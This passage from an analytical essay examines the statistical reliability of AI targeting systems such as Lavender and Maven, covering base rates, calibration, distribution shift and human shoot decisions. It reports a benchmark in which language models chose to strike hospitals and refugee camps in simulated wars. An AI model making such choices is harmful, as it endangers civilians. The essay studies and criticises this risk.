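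The size of the sample is a smaller concern, since with 300 people chance would make a result of 90 per cent uncertain by only about three or four percentage points either way. The later change in threshold matters more, because the sample described the list only at the original threshold. According to Abraham's senior source, on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Suppose the original list had 20,000 names at 90 per cent precision, and lowering the threshold added 17,000 names, of whom 60 per cent were militants. Precision for the whole list would fall to 76 per cent, while officers went on quoting 90. A shortage of targets is a bad reason to lower a threshold, because it changes neither the harm of a mistaken attack nor the gain from a correct one.

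Later reporting has brought more witnesses but has not resolved these questions. *NAZA*, a 2026 Israeli-made film named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, draws on 24 military and intelligence whistleblowers, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the army again denied that AI selected targets, and also denied ignoring the results of strikes. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds that Lavender violates IHL. Outsiders still have to rely on disputed descriptions. RUSI, a British defence think tank, noted in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024) that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its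 systems to inspection.

Even a sound precision figure leaves out how many attacks it covers. The IDF told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that its tools had raised accuracy and minimized collateral damage. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a strongly critical analysis in +972, answers that better accuracy per strike can come with vastly more strikes. The number of people misidentified can then rise even as precision improves. An army that attacks 1,000 people at 80 per cent precision misidentifies 200, while one that attacks 10,000 at 95 per cent misidentifies 500. Whether this happened in Gaza depends on how many attacks the army would have made without the software, which is hard to establish. Ben Daniel cites the army's count of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in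 the whole 51-day war of 2014.

### From a name on a list to a strike

Even a correct list can lead to an attack on the wrong person. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides AI-assisted targeting into three main stages. It illustrates them with the reported account of Lavender, without assuming that the account is true. *Legal qualification* decides which class of people an army may attack, such as members of a certain armed group. *Classification* decides whether a person belongs to that class. *Identification or location* establishes that the person at a given place is the one on the list.

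Soldiers usually need either to classify a person or to identify him, but not both. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform has to classify him but need not know his name. A team sent after a named commander has to identify him, but he has already been classified. An army that compiles a list of people from data and then searches for them must do both correctly. Wolf argues that the verification duty covers every stage, since careless identification would otherwise undo careful classification.

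Errors multiply across the steps of an attack. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people on a list are fighters. Tracking software reports that all 1,000 are at home and is right in 90 per cent of cases, including 810 of the fighters. A tenth of those fighters leave before the bomb falls, so 729 attacks reach a fighter and 271 do not. Each step is 90 per cent reliable, but the whole process is only 73 per cent reliable. If the army also counted too many kinds of people as fighters, and a fifth of the 729 are police officers whom the law protects, only about 583 attacks hit lawful targets. These figures assume the errors are independent, but a single fact, such as a borrowed phone, can cause both a wrong rating and a wrong location.

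Abraham's sources described errors of this kind. The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, who was then bombed at home with his family. Another source recalled a target whom the army located at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building. Checking the names, as the army did to get its 90 per cent figure, would have caught neither kind of error. The sources said the army also stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior targets, which removed the best chance of measuring how reliable the whole process was. The IDF disputes that it ignored results.

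Much of Wolf's analysis concerns the features that software uses to classify people. Some features make a person a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Others are proxies that only correlate with being a lawful target, such as wearing a uniform or, in the reports on Lavender, changing phones often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. No weak proxy is enough alone, but several together may be. In Wolf's illustration, a person with all ten proxies in a set has a 90 per cent chance of being a target, and a person with nine may have an 80 or 75 per cent chance, depending on which one is missing.

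Choosing how close a match to require means trading false positives against false negatives. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a full match is right 99 per cent of the time, but only half of the real targets match fully. Accepting a 90 per cent match would find more targets but also flag more civilians. The first precaution is therefore to measure how often the software is wrong, because a commander cannot otherwise judge whether any other precaution is worth the military disadvantage it brings. Among 200 flagged people, a precaution that halves the errors would spare 20 civilians if 20 per cent of those flagged were civilians, but only one if 1 per cent were.

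However, Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for two different quantities, and the difference between them is central to Bayes' theorem. Wolf defines it as the share of civilians whom the software wrongly flags, but in these examples it is the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the example of the million adults, the first is 10 per cent and the second is 78 per cent. An army that reported the first as the second would drastically understate the danger to civilians.

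Other precautions apply at particular stages:

- Before using the software, an army can compare its errors with those of human analysts and choose the slower method if that spares enough civilians. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software must do worse.
- When setting up the classification, it can look for better proxies, demand a closer match, or remove features that reflect bias in the training data, such as ethnicity.
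- When reviewing a flagged person, an operator can apply a test that the software has not already used, or look at some of the data and ask whether the result is plausible.
- When locating the person, the army can require stronger proof of identity than a phone signal.

The reported check that a target was male is a weak test because it cannot detect a civilian man. If 100 of 1,000 flagged people are civilians and 20 of those are women, it removes 20 errors and leaves 80. A reviewer who caught 80 of the 100 by examining fresh evidence would leave only 20, though the review would take longer and would reject some real fighters. Whether the law requires the longer review depends on whether it is feasible, which Wolf takes to mean that the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. When a system makes many errors and there is no urgent deadline, it is hard to see how a 20-second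 check could be enough.

### Searching a crowd for one face

Facial recognition could replace the phone signal as proof of identity, but it also has a base-rate problem. The software locates a face in an image, converts its structure into a mathematical "faceprint", and compares this with faceprints in a database. Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025), in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, report success rates above 99 per cent with good, purpose-made photographs. Most of the images a drone captures will be of lower quality, such as pictures of people in motion, and error rates for these can reach 20 per cent or more.

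Suppose a drone scans 50,000 faces for one commander, and the software wrongly matches only one innocent person in a thousand. It will produce about 50 false matches and at most one true one, so any given match has at best a 2 per cent chance of being the commander. Now suppose that soldiers have followed an informant to a house and already think it 50 per cent likely that the man inside is the commander. If the same software recognizes the real commander 90 per cent of the time, a match raises the probability to 99.9 per cent. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the second match is far more reliable because other evidence had already made the man likely to be the commander.

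Rosenzweig and Pacholska recount an experiment in which few or none of the people scanned were in the database. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of the US Congress with police photographs of people who had been arrested. The software wrongly matched 28 of 533 members, or about 5 per cent. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold at 80 per cent, although it recommended 95 per cent for police work. A higher threshold would probably have removed many of the false matches but produced more false negatives. Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information on the threshold that any military uses in combat.

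## When a machine's confidence score can be trusted

Amazon's recommended setting of 95 per cent is a cut-off on a confidence score, the number that recognition software attaches to each result. An attacker can compare a score with the legal threshold only if the score matches the probability that the result is correct, and premise 3 fails wherever it does not. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from 2021, describes an experimental US Air Force program that was right about 25 per cent of the time on images from an unfamiliar angle, although its confidence scores put the figure at 90 per cent.

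### How to measure calibration

Imagine software that gives each vehicle in a drone video a score S between 0 and 1 for being military. Let Y be 1 if the vehicle is military and 0 if it is civilian, and assume for simplicity that every military vehicle is a lawful target. The software is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

This is the earlier definition in symbols. Of the vehicles that score 0.9, 90 per cent must be military, and the proportion must match the score at every other value too.

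To check this, testers need vehicles whose true status they know. They group the vehicles by score and work out what share of each group is military. A reliability diagram plots that share against the score. For calibrated software the points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the software is overconfident. Here are the results of an invented test on 1,000 vehicles, 400 of them military:

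| Score | Vehicles | Military | Share military | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 40 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 280 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of vehicles in each group. In this test it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.10. This average understates the danger, because an attacker picks targets from the last row, where the gap is 0.2. The score there is 0.9, which passes the threshold of 0.83 from the earlier example of a second look, but the real probability is 0.7, which is below it. The expected calibration error also depends on how testers group the vehicles, so figures from two tests may not be comparable.

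Calibrated software can still be useless. A program that gave all 1,000 vehicles the base rate, 0.4, would have a calibration error of zero but could not tell a tank from a bus. The Brier score, the average of (S − Y)², penalizes both poor calibration and failure to tell vehicles apart. Lower is better. The software in the table scores 0.186, and the program that always answers 0.4 scores 0.24. Correcting the software's three confidence scores to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 would lower its Brier score to 0.168.

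All these measures are averages over the cases in the test. If vehicles with a score of 0.9 are military 99 per cent of the time in open desert and 81 per cent of the time in towns, a test with equal numbers of these vehicles from each setting will show perfect calibration at that score. An attacker in a town would be wrong almost twice as often as the score implies.

### Why neural networks are overconfident

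Most image-recognition software uses a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples by adjusting many internal settings. The network computes a raw score for each possible label, and a standard formula turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. The formula does not ensure that these numbers match how often the network is right, even though they look like probabilities.

Training tends to push a network's confidence scores too high. Each adjustment is meant to raise the score the network gives the correct label. Even after the network classifies nearly all the training images correctly, training can keep raising those scores from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. On new images the network makes more mistakes, but its scores stay high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues documented this effect in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The large networks of the time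 were more accurate than a small one from the 1990s, but their confidence scores matched their actual accuracy much less closely.

They also showed that a simple fix, temperature scaling, often works well. Engineers divide all the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, which they choose to best fit labelled images that the network did not train on. With two labels, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. A score of 0.99 becomes about 0.91. The ranking of the vehicles stays the same, so the software gets no better at telling a tank from a truck. Temperature scaling also leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so it could not fully correct the software in the table. More flexible methods could, but they need more labelled images.

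### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction keeps the network's scores unchanged and uses them to produce a set of labels, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. Suppose engineers want the set to include the right label at least 90 per cent of the time, and have 99 labelled vehicles that the network did not train on. For each vehicle, they subtract the score the network gave the correct label from 1, so a higher result means a larger error. They sort the 99 results and find the 90th smallest, which might be 0.65. For a new vehicle, the software then lists every label with a score of at least 0.35. A vehicle that scores 0.9 for "military" and 0.1 for "civilian" gets only the "military" label, while one that scores 0.55 and 0.45 gets both, which leaves its status unresolved.

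This works even with a badly calibrated network, though a poor one will return both labels more often. The guarantee holds only if new vehicles come from the same mix as the 99, and it applies to all vehicles together, not specifically to those labelled "military". Out of 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, the software might give the single label "military" to all 100 and also to 100 of the 900 civilian vehicles. The set would contain the right label for 900 of the 1,000 vehicles, as guaranteed, but half of the 200 vehicles labelled "military" would be civilian.

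Engineers can instead run the procedure on civilian vehicles alone and limit the share of them that lose the label "civilian". With a limit of 1 per cent, the software would on average mislabel no more than 9 of the 900. This protection is much closer to the one civilians have under the doubt rule.

### Language models' stated confidence

A user can ask a large language model how sure it is. The answer, such as "90 per cent", is generated text like the rest of the reply, and it differs from the probability that the model computes internally for each possible next word. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's internal probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after its initial training, with a calibration error of 0.007. After the further training that turned it into an assistant, the error rose to 0.074.

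*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to train models to be better calibrated. Training often rewards a model only for correct answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. The researchers had models state a confidence with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of question outside the training set. However, those questions had known answers, and an intelligence officer rarely has a confirmed answer to whether a house is a headquarters.

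This matters for targeting because militaries already use language models alongside recognition software. The US military's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that language models can help the system's users interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns in thousands of detections. If a model's summary describes a building as "probably a supply depot", somebody should have tested the confidence that "probably" expresses.

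### Why calibration may not survive in war

A machine's confidence scores are calibrated on a set of cases if they match how often it is right in those cases. The scores may not stay calibrated in the field if the cases there are different, a problem called distribution shift.

A change in the base rate is the easiest shift to calculate. Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated in a test where half the people are hostile. The test starts from even odds, and a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence behind the score multiplies the odds by 9. In a town where 3 per cent of people are hostile, the odds start at 3 to 97. Multiplying by 9 gives 27 to 97, a probability of about 22 per cent. Bayes' theorem gave the same result for the classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time. A person in the town would need a score of about 0.997 to have a 90 per cent probability of being hostile.

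An army that knows the new base rate can correct every score in this way, provided that hostile people and civilians each still look as they did in the test. But it often knows the base rate only roughly. If the share of hostile people could be anywhere between 1 and 10 per cent, the chance that a person with a score of 0.9 is hostile could be anywhere from 8 to 50 per cent.

No such formula exists for changes in how things look. The Air Force program had been trained on images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it images of several missiles from a sensor looking almost straight down. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data for the result and called the program "confidently wrong". Temperature scaling on more oblique images would not have helped, because the program performed well on those. Defense One's account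 gives no sample size, so the 25 per cent is a rough figure, but the 65-point gap is too large for that to matter much.

Project Maven ran into similar trouble in several countries. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of the dusty yellow ground in the Afghan footage. In Ukraine the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. This was partly because the US agency responsible for the models had not usually trained them on destroyed equipment, according to C4ISRNET's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*. A burnt-out tank is a particularly awkward case because it is easy to recognize as a tank, but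 attacking it usually brings no military advantage.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested the standard methods for correcting confidence scores under such conditions in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They degraded ordinary photographs in steps with effects such as blur, noise and fog. Temperature scaling that worked on the clean photographs became much less effective as the images got worse. Averaging the output of several separately trained networks worked better, but calibration still declined.

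Unlike fog, an enemy can deliberately change what the camera sees. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things known to hinder Maven. If engineers found last month that 95 per cent of objects with a score of 0.95 were real launchers, and the enemy has since built 50 good dummies, that figure no longer shows how likely an object with that score is to be real. Camouflage mostly produces false negatives. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a claim by Ihor Matviyuk, who runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Missed targets endanger civilians if an army responds by accepting weaker matches.

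### How well Maven recognizes objects

The best-known figures for a military recognition system are Pentagon data on Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, which repeats the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Airwars links the 30 per cent figure to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and other press accounts say the task was recognizing tanks. Without the original test, it is hard to say exactly which conditions or objects the figures cover.

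It is unfair to compare the software's 30 per cent accuracy in bad weather with the analysts' 84 per cent, as people often do, because fog and snow hamper analysts too and the article gives no bad-weather figure for them. An accuracy of 60 per cent also does not show whether the software's confidence scores can be trusted. If software is right 60 per cent of the time and gives scores of about 0.6, its scores match its accuracy, and a commander with a threshold of 0.83 would know not to rely on it alone. Scores of 0.95 from the same software would mislead that commander. The reported figures do not show which of these cases Maven was closer to.

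The project's results have varied a great deal. In its first field trial, in the Middle East in 2017, the software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent after just over a week of updates, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, says that the early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Yet during a live raid there, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. *Point, click, destroy* describes a similar case, in which a shepherd walked into view just before a drone strike. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, and Maven, given the same video later, took less than a second.

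Software that is less accurate on average can still benefit civilians. The Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point says that algorithms can process more images than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. Processing more images also produces more mistakes. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it was deployed in Ukraine. At that rate, someone searching 100 square kilometres would have to discard about 1,000 incorrect detections.

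The software has probably improved since the 2024 figures. CSIS says that the Maven Smart System performs dramatically better than it did in exercises in 2023 and 2024, but those exercises measured how few people a targeting cell needed, and CSIS gives no newer recognition rate. Progress on the weapons themselves looks slower. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the drones she investigated, though algorithms trained on Chinese ships could sometimes recognize a destroyer.

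### Combat records that hide mistakes

An army could in principle keep its scores calibrated by comparing them with the results of its attacks. To do this, it would need to know whom it had hit, but often nobody checks. Officers reported that this was the case for strikes on the junior targets Lavender identified.

The gaps in the record are systematic. Suppose an army kills 100 people, each of whom its software gave a 0.9 probability of being a fighter, and 70 were fighters and 30 were civilians. Investigators prove that 10 of the dead were civilians and record the other 90 as fighters by default. The software will appear perfectly calibrated. If engineers retrain it on these records, it will learn to give high scores to people who resemble the 20 misrecorded civilians. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in 2012 that the Obama administration used a similar default,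 in effect counting all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, so an engineer could fairly count the detection as a success. But a recognition rate for vehicles does not measure how often the people in them are lawful targets.

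The army also lacks feedback on people with low scores. It doesn't attack them, so it seldom learns how many of them were fighters. If it retrains the machine only on the people it attacked, it has results only for high scores and has to guess about the rest.

### What testing can prove

That leaves tests on cases where the truth is known. Even a flawless result only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of completing 300 independent trials without an error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. An error-free run of 300 therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. For other error-free runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 trials. One error in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 per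 cent.

The classifier that searched a million adults had to flag no more than about 0.3 per cent of civilians to reach 90 per cent precision. To show that it met this limit, testers would have to run it on nearly 1,000 civilians without it flagging any. To check its calibration by confirming that 90 per cent of vehicles with a score of 0.9 are military, give or take three percentage points, testers need almost 400 vehicles with that score. To check this separately for each combination of four kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, they need about 4,600.

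The trials also have to be independent, which is easy to forget with video. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that Maven's first algorithms assessed every frame separately, so their detections flickered on and off until analysts stopped using the algorithms. Three hundred frames of one truck are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever causes an error in one frame is likely to be present in the next.

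Above all, the limit applies only to the version tested and the conditions of the test. In the first months of the Ukraine war, American teams gathered new satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight, which by Manson's account soon made them useful. But each retraining also produced a new version. Faster adaptation to the battlefield therefore makes an army's old test results weaker evidence about the software it is using.

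A system can score well overall and still fail often in the cases that matter most. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that recognizes enemy armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles. If a test included 980 armoured vehicles and 20 buses, the drone would make about 12 errors and score 98.8 per cent overall. Trumbull proposes restricting where and when the drone operates, for example to at least 500 feet from any school and to night-time, when buses are usually parked and empty. This is sensible, and it narrows the range of conditions that testers have to cover. But the drone would then need testing at night, because its error rate on buses may be different in the dark.

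Military planners apply the same reasoning at sea. Manson told Bateman that officials expect to accept more error in the western Pacific than in a city. They assume that commercial ships will have had time to leave a declared area, so almost everything still there will be hostile. In effect, the declaration is meant to raise the base rate of hostile ships, but the assumption fails if a fishing boat's crew has not heard the announcement.

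Two tests with the same error rate can deserve very different levels of trust. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose that regulators judge the knowledge behind a risk estimate separately from the estimate. Regulators would ask whether the data are relevant, the assumptions hold and experts agree. An error rate of 1 per cent measured on a desert test range would have little relevance if the weapon were to be used in a city.

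### A benchmark of language models' choices

Recognition tests do not show what a system would do with a correct identification. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined this by having three language models fight simulated air wars. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries, and each country chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 possible actions included diplomacy and strikes on military targets. They also included strikes on five dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power plant, and on five targets that Drinkall classed as purely civilian, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Each model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

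| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

With up to 252 choices per simulation, even LLaMA-3.1 picked a civilian target only about 1.4 per cent of the time. That is still alarming, because the menu clearly identified refugee camps, so better calibration could not have prevented these choices. The only statistically clear difference between models in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and region had no clear effect on that number. The models also chose strikes that were more harmful as the crises went on. The average casualty value for dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, although the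 values Drinkall assigned to these strikes are rough estimates, each based on three historical attacks.

The models were general-purpose products, and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to current models. A buyer could still use the same method to test whatever model a contractor proposes to install.

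### Letting the system abstain

A system could classify only the clear cases and mark the rest as undecided. An autonomous weapon would then hold fire on the undecided cases, and a decision-support system would send them to an analyst. This fits the doubt rule and follows from the earlier arithmetic on the value of a second look. In the invented vehicle test, the highest score after correction is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.83, the software should recommend no attacks, and the 400 vehicles in the top group become candidates for further checks.

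Developers who want a model to abstain when it is unsure have to reward abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", which teaches models to guess. They suggest telling the model a confidence target t, then giving one point for a correct answer, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and scoring abstention as zero. At a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 90 per cent. A legal threshold of 0.9 implies the same ratio of C to B, so a military could base its software's penalty on the judgement its commanders have already made about mistaken attacks.

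The Air Force program needed a separate check on whether an image resembled anything in its training data. Its scores were high when it was wrong, so abstaining on the basis of the score alone would not have prevented its errors. The operators knew that the new sensor pointed almost straight down, and a simple rule blocking results from untested angles would have caught the problem without any estimate of confidence. Similar rules could cover snow, unfamiliar regions or a type of vehicle that has just entered the war, though a clever decoy would still get past them.

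Test reports also have to state how often the system abstains. Software that accepts a tenth of cases, is right on 99 per cent of those and abstains on the rest may be safe, but it leaves nine-tenths of cases undecided. Someone under pressure to find more targets may then widen the range of cases it accepts, as reportedly happened with Lavender's threshold.

Cases that the software leaves undecided go to people. Ukrainian drone companies told Livingstone that they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator, and Matviyuk said this was to protect civilians. But the undecided cases will tend to be the ones where objects are obscured by smoke, partly hidden or unfamiliar, and analysts who were right 84 per cent of the time overall will probably do worse on those.

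## How people judge whether a target is hostile

An analyst who takes over a case that software has left undecided rarely calculates anything. The analyst judges that a man in the footage looks like a farmer or a bomb-layer, and feels some degree of confidence in that judgement. Premise 3 applies to this feeling as much as to a confidence score, because an attacker can rely on it only if how sure people feel roughly matches how often they are right.

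### Intuition as recognition

The psychologist Gary Klein began by studying people whose hunches are good. In the 1980s, he and two colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two. That option came to mind because the fire resembled others they had seen over a decade or more. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem, and considered another only if they could not make the first one work. Nurses in newborn intensive care showed a similar skill. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers eventually got them to describe the cues they used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

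As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of knowing did not fade when he learned this.

Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about intuition, but they mostly agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They accept that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has stored in memory. Such a judgement deserves trust only if the environment contains regular cues to what is going on and the person has had long practice at reading them, with quick, clear feedback.

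Confidence is not a reliable sign that a judgement is sound, because people tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, whatever its quality. Several weak reports that repeat one another can therefore make them very confident. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected the patients he suspected and his hunches seemed to be correct.

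"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" groups warfare with poker as a field where good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. That may be true of tactics, but a rough assessment suggests that the tasks involved in identifying a target differ a lot in how well they meet the paper's two conditions for skilled intuition.

| Task | Regular cues | Quick and reliable feedback |
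|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of vehicle in a clear photograph | Yes | Yes, in training on known images |
| Finding bombs at a checkpoint | Some | Yes, if guards search the vehicles |
| Telling an attacking aircraft from an airliner on radar | Some, though an attacker can imitate an airliner | Plenty on airliners, almost none on attackers |
| Inferring a man's intentions from drone video | Weak, and different from place to place | Rare, late and sometimes wrong |

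Kahneman and Klein cite a review of professions that fits this pattern. It found real expertise among photo interpreters and test pilots, but poor performance among intelligence analysts. The finding about analysts may be too harsh. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. But those forecasts concerned political events whose outcomes anyone could look up later, and it is often much harder to check whether a man seen killed in a drone video was hostile.

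### Telling targets apart and being ready to fire

Someone who shoots a farmer may have been unable to tell farmers from bomb-layers, or may have been too ready to shoot. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists then adopted, separates these two causes of error.

Suppose that everyone an observer sees gives some impression of menace. Hostile people give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The observer calls "hostile" everyone whose impression passes a cutoff. The hit rate is the share of hostile people the observer calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people who get the same label. The distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

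d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For a hit rate of 84 per cent it is about 1, and for a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent about −1, so d′ is about 2. The same observer can produce very different rates by moving the cutoff:

| Cutoff (standard deviations above the average harmless person) | Hits | False alarms | Precision if 1 person in 20 is hostile |
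|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 14% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 35% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 72% |

d′ is 2 in every row. A soldier who lost a friend to a roadside bomb yesterday, or whose orders have become more permissive, might move from the second row to the first without becoming any worse at telling hostile targets from others. Stricter orders move the observer down the table.

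Moving the cutoff is sometimes correct. Under the earlier formula for the threshold, the observer should need less evidence if attackers really have become more common or if a missed one would kill more people. Fear causes errors when it moves the cutoff further than the danger justifies.

The last row roughly matches what Norway's "more likely than not" standard would require of this observer, because the least menacing person labelled hostile there is about as likely to be harmless as hostile. Under that standard, the observer would miss 69 per cent of hostile people. Different orders could reduce those misses only by increasing false alarms. But if a closer view raised d′ from 2 to 3, the observer could catch 69 per cent of hostile people instead of 31 per cent, with the same false-alarm rate.

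### Experiments on the decision to shoot

The best-known experiments concern police work. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues showed students photographs of Black and white men holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone. The students had well under a second to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". They gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and lost 20 for shooting an unarmed one. If they didn't shoot, they gained 5 points when the man was unarmed and lost 40 when he was armed. By the threshold formula, this scoring makes shooting worthwhile whenever the chance of a gun exceeds one third, so the game favoured shooting.

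When the time limit was tightest, the students made enough errors for a signal detection analysis. They could tell guns from harmless objects about equally well regardless of the man's race, but they set a lower cutoff for shooting Black men.

Training seems to affect that readiness. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues compared police officers with members of the public. The officers were faster and more accurate and, unlike the public, did not set a lower cutoff for shooting Black men. They still reacted more quickly when the picture matched the stereotype, so the association remained. Either they had learned to keep it from determining whether they fired, or their profession had selected people who could.

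In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (2015), Biggs, Cain and Mitroff had some participants practise stopping an action they had already begun. Those participants afterwards shot fewer simulated civilians. This suggests that some people who shoot a civilian recognize the mistake but cannot stop in time, an error that neither d′ nor the cutoff describes well.

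Studies of friend-or-foe identification resemble combat more closely. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (2015), Wilson, Head and colleagues gave participants infrared guns and had them confront research assistants who played friends or foes. When most of the people they met were foes, participants fired faster and shot more of the friends. The samples were very small, but the result is plausible. A unit that has met only fighters all morning has good reason to expect another, but the next person it meets may not be a fighter.

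Tired soldiers get worse at telling friend from foe. In *Sleep Restriction and Cognitive Load Affect Performance on a Simulated Marksmanship Task* (2019), Smith, Cooper and colleagues limited serving soldiers to two hours' sleep a day for three days. The soldiers shot as accurately as before, but in the harder version of the task they increasingly confused friends with foes. They believed that their performance had not changed, so a commander could not have relied on their own judgement of whether they were fit to continue.

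None of these experiments reproduces the legal question. Participants had to recognize a gun or an identifying mark, and their mistakes harmed nobody. In many war zones, whether a person is visibly armed is not a reliable sign of whether they are a lawful target, because a farmer may own a rifle and a commander may carry no weapon.

### Overconfidence and neglected base rates

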